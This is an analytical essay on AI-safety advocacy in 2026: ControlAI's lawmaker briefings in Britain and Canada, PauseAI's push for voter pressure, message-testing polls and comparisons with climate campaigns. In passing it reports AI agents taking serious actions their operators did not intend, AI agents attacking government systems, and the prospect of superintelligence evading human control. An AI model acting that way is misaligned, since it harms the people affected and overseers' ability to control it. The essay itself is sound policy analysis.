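The voters who turned against data centres in November 2026 were mostly worried about their electricity bills. Campaigners who fear that people could lose control of AI disagree about how much such voters can help them. Some go directly to legislators, as Segerie recommends, and explain the danger to each one individually. Others want enough voters to care about AI that legislators have to act, whatever their own views.

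### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could evade human control. It had no contacts among British parliamentarians when it began writing to them in late 2024. Its staff ask for a meeting, explain the risk, and invite the parliamentarian to sign a public statement. They then suggest next steps, such as speaking in a debate or proposing an amendment.

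García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes more than 150 meetings up to February 2026. Of these, 140 were first briefings, and in 126 of them she spoke to the parliamentarian and not just to staff. ControlAI's statement says that AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and asks Britain to introduce the binding regulation it has promised. ControlAI kept the word "extinction" even though several MPs and aides who saw the statement early on told her that nobody would sign anything containing it.

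By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, according to lgonza's post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Its two authors disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. They estimate that about three staff did the work, and that 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting.

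That rate is high, but it covers only people who agreed to meet. Even if all 160 or so meetings had been with new people, a rate of 48.5% would produce only about 78 signatures. The many other signatories presumably signed by e-mail or before their meeting began. This fits García Martínez's account, in which the first ten supporters were the hardest to win and the next 30 or 40 came steadily, one briefing at a time. After that, she says, supporters introduced their colleagues and the campaign began to spread without her. She adds that sexualised deepfakes and the pace of AI development also made MPs more receptive.

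The professional lobbyists in Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer's experiments had no significant effect on American state legislators. ControlAI's results look much better, but signing a statement commits a legislator to less than voting for a bill does. ControlAI also had no comparison group of similar MPs it had not approached.

The forum post instead compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, including these three:

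| Campaign | Parliamentary supporters | Time | Supporters per year | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ControlAI** | 125 | 16 months | 94 | Briefings |
| **Zero Hour (climate and nature)** | 246 | About 5.5 years | 45 | Pressure from constituents |
| **People's Pledge (EU referendum)** | 87 | About 12 months | 87 | Public pressure and local referendums |
| **The Big Ask (climate law)** | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | Letters from voters |

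ControlAI recruited quickly for a small group with an unfamiliar cause. But the Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth launched in 2005, got the law it campaigned for, the Climate Change Act of 2008. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs in support. The campaign shows that the number of signatures is a poor guide to what a campaign will achieve, since most of its supporters had only added their names to a parliamentary motion. Its success does not prove that letters work better than briefings, because it had far more staff than ControlAI and most politicians already accepted that the climate was changing.

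### What the signatures have changed in law

These campaigns have not yet changed the law, though they have affected the agenda. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored the amendment. The bill was still before Parliament in November, when the government promised its own amendment on a different issue, whether the bill's rules should cover government services.

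In September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted the bill and that bills from individual members very rarely become law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support the bill and that the government called it the wrong approach. The signatories included 15 former ministers, who can get a hearing but no longer decide policy.

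The ministers who decide AI policy hear mostly from industry. According to the forum post, ministers had at least 530 meetings on AI with the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. In the science and technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one.

The British government has refused to legislate despite knowing about the risks. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AI agents had taken serious actions their operators did not intend. A month later, he declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", arguing that Britain lacked the infrastructure to build superintelligence and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop the most advanced language models there. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier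 AI safety* (Breese, 2026) called the copyright claim an overstatement, because a company that trains on unlicensed material risks being sued but is unlikely to be committing a crime.

On 19 November MPs held their first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes its sponsor's demand for binding rules. Eleven days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, reports that the prime minister set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement on human control of AI when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He did not propose a law binding developers.

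ControlAI's supporters could reasonably claim to have made this speech easier to give, but Burnham had more immediate reasons to give it. Two days earlier he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A recent cyberattack on the welfare department appeared to have involved AI tools. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript published by an MP who questioned him, shows Burnham reading from a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute had just warned him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. If anyone persuaded Burnham, it was probably officials and company heads, helped by recent events.

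### Hearings in Canada

One ControlAI employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months. Andrea (2026) says in *ControlAI's 2025 impact report* that this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. The witnesses included two people from ControlAI and several from other organisations that warn about advanced AI. Only ControlAI claims that its work led to the hearings, but the claim is plausible because a committee needs just a few interested members to hold a hearing. The hearings gave lawmakers another chance to learn about the risk but did not oblige them to act.

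The Canadian statement asks for more than the British one. According to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*, it calls on Canada to negotiate an international ban on superintelligence, with checks to ensure that countries comply. Its signatories include the Liberal MPs Judy Sgro and Jonathan Wilkinson.

### The case for going to voters

Holly Elmore founded the American branch of PauseAI, which wants a worldwide halt to developing the most powerful models until it is safe to continue. She thinks people who worry about AI have relied too much on working inside companies and governments. Officials who know that voters support them can concede less to industry lobbyists. Outside pressure also helps insiders, because a company that fears worse publicity is more likely to let independent experts test its models. Elmore compares this with animal welfare,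 where meat producers have more reason to deal with moderate groups when radical ones are protesting.

She thinks campaigners should tell legislators what the public wants and leave the drafting to specialists. She prefers "pause" to "regulate" because it is harder to misinterpret. A legislator who promises to regulate AI might mean almost anything, whereas even a badly designed pause would probably slow development. A pause would also shift the burden of proof from those who say the models are dangerous to the companies, which would have to prove them safe.

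Elmore also expects public campaigns to convince some officials directly, so her strategy does not assume that their beliefs are unimportant. ControlAI uses public pressure too. Its British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 e-mails to politicians, which by the forum post's estimate led directly to between five and ten signatures. That is at least 1,000 e-mails per signature, a much lower success rate than the briefings had, although García Martínez thinks the e-mails also made the issue more salient to MPs who signed later.

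### Which warnings people say would move them

The Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public over AI, agrees with Elmore that campaigners need voters but doubts that warnings of extinction will win them. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem, but 60% were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57% about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid messages about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond more to dangers they can connect to their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations for AI specifically.

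They then tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, prevents people from rating everything highly. It also produces a lot of data, since each message appeared about 3,500 times.

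In the simplest form of scoring, a message gains a point when someone picks it as the best and loses one when someone picks it as the worst. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Messages about inequality, mental health and extinction did worse, with extinction last overall and last or second last in most demographic groups.

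The scores are relative, because people had to choose a worst message each time they chose a best one. Extinction would still have come last if all 18 messages had alarmed people but it had alarmed them slightly less than the others. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. Mental health scored low mostly because of one badly received message about an AI therapist, and without it the theme's average was about zero.

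A more serious problem is that respondents only said which messages would move them to act, for example by signing a petition. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Average scores also hide small, committed groups. Suppose a message about jobs mildly appeals to 60 people in 100 and gets two of them to write to their MP, while one about extinction doesn't appeal to 95 but gets the other five to write. The jobs message would score higher on the test, but the extinction message would produce more letters. The test is useful for choosing an advertisement aimed at everyone, but it doesn't show that campaigns about extinction cannot work.

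### Whether fear of losing control has changed

Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60%. They base this on separate polls, including a British government survey from 2023 and their own five-country survey from 2025. The polls show that concern was widespread in both years, but not whether it was stable, because they didn't repeat the same question over time.

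For the same reason, showing that concern halved by 2026 would require answers to the same question from similar groups of people. If one pollster asks whether people are concerned at all and gets 60%, and another asks for their three biggest worries and gets 30%, the different questions could explain the whole gap. In the October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of American voters feared that AI could escape control, which makes a halving hard to believe, at least in the United States.

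### The risk of making AI a partisan issue

Many people who prefer briefings fear that a mass movement would make AI a partisan issue, as happened with climate change in the United States. Elmore takes this seriously, and imagines Trump adopting the slogan "Pause AI" and his opponents then rejecting it. But she thinks AI will become partisan with or without campaigners, and that a movement with members from both parties offers some protection. Felix de Simone, PauseAI's US organising director, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that campaigners must avoid repeating what happened with climate change "at all costs".

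American voters are so far much less divided over AI than over climate. In the Annenberg survey, the parties were 22 points apart on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 56 points on federal climate policy in the Pew survey. But that could change. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, both on the left, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and described it as a measure against "AI oligarchs" (Washington Examiner, *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate, Republican voters may react against a cause that prominent Democrats have taken up.

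Briefing politicians can also make AI a partisan issue. Members of Congress divided along party lines over the environment before voters did, so recruiting a prominent politician as a champion may do more to make the issue partisan than a street protest would. ControlAI has limited this risk in Britain by recruiting politicians from several parties at once.

### Bad rules and soft messages

Anton Leicht, a researcher who writes about AI policy, worries that a popular movement would demand the wrong things. Child-safety laws and bans on data centres attract many supporters, but neither does much to reduce catastrophic risk. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he argues that the field's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's general support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both. In April 2026 police arrested a man accused of throwing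 a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The suspect had reportedly posted in PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack, but opponents can use such incidents against everyone who shares the cause.

Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the groups which organise voters will shape the result. Trippenbach and colleagues add that rules written for familiar harms can also cover rarer ones. If suicides among chatbot users led to a law requiring companies to test chatbots before release, a government could later use the inspectors and procedures created by that law to test for loss of control. They admit that legislators might stop at age limits. The data-centre votes support Leicht's concern more than their hope, because those votes left AI models unregulated.

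De Simone and others make nearly the opposite complaint, that insiders trust AI companies too much and let them set the terms of debate. An adviser who wants to be invited back may talk about cyberattacks and leave out extinction, so the official learns nothing about the larger danger. ControlAI's experience suggests that this caution is often unnecessary, since more than 100 politicians signed a statement that began with extinction. But the British statement calls only for binding regulation, while ControlAI wants a ban, so an MP who signed it acknowledged the danger in public without necessarily supporting a ban.

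Elmore's supporters can also point to Narayan and Burnham, who both acknowledged serious risks but had not proposed a binding law by the end of November. This is fairly good evidence that informed officials may not act without pressure from voters. It is not conclusive, because ministers may sincerely prefer an international agreement, and ControlAI has been working for only two years.

### What campaigners learn from climate change

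Writers who want a mass movement draw several lessons from climate campaigning. Erik Hoel argued in 2023 that environmentalists in 1970 were right to start protesting without a complete plan, and that AI campaigners should do the same. De Simone argues that campaigners should distrust the AI industry, because oil companies misled the public about what their products did to the climate. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, told Transformer that climate groups succeeded by using many tactics towards one goal. She cites Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to campaign for home insulation. The public disliked the tactic and the group said it had failed, but Social Change Lab found that the campaign made insulation a more prominent issue and helped more moderate groups win policy changes.

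The comparison is limited because climate campaigners have been at work for decades, while many AI campaigners expect dangerous systems within a few years. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, prefers the example of the movement to abolish slavery, but that movement took 20 years to end the British slave trade and about 30 more to end slavery. If the danger is close, persuading a few officials may be the only way to change policy in time, though a sudden accident could mobilise voters even faster.

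Climate change also causes floods and heatwaves that people can see, but nobody has experienced a loss of control over superintelligence. This difference has narrowed since AI agents began attacking government systems in 2026. Visible harm may also matter less than campaigners think, because Brulle and colleagues' first study found that extreme weather had no effect on Americans' concern about climate change.

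In other ways, AI should be easier to regulate than carbon emissions. Cutting emissions affects power stations, farms, cars and home heating around the world, whereas only a few companies can train the most advanced AI models, and most of them rely on chips from one supplier, Nvidia. A government could regulate these companies without asking voters to pay more for petrol. But each company has a lot to lose, and Skocpol's account of the cap-and-trade bill suggests that a small number of well-organised companies can be hard to beat.

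The movement is also tiny by comparison. A San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer, while a 1982 rally in New York for a nuclear freeze drew at least 750,000. Climate groups could unite around cutting emissions, but screenwriters, parents, residents near data centres and people who fear extinction want different things from AI policy.

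### How each side could measure its success

ControlAI counts meetings and signatures, which show how hard it has worked and how many politicians will take a public position. To find out whether briefings change what legislators do, it could choose 200 MPs it has never contacted, then approach a random half now and the rest a year later. It could compare how often each group asked questions, sponsored amendments and voted for binding rules during that year. The comparison should include MPs who refused a meeting, because those who accept are probably already more sympathetic. ControlAI could also check whether signatories who become ministers still support the statement.

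PauseAI and Seismic could measure what people do instead of relying on stated reactions. They could send messages about jobs, children or extinction to randomly chosen parts of a mailing list and record how many people in each group write to a legislator, what they ask for, and whether they write again six months later. Over a longer period, the share of people who name AI, unprompted, as their country's most important problem would show whether the issue was becoming more important to the public. It would be even more useful to know how many voters would abandon a candidate over AI.

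Both sides could also name in advance a vote they hope to influence, such as one on Sobel's emergency shutdown powers or on compulsory testing in the US Senate, and predict who would support the measure without their campaign. Legislators who voted differently than predicted, and their staff, could then be asked whether a briefing or constituents had made the difference.
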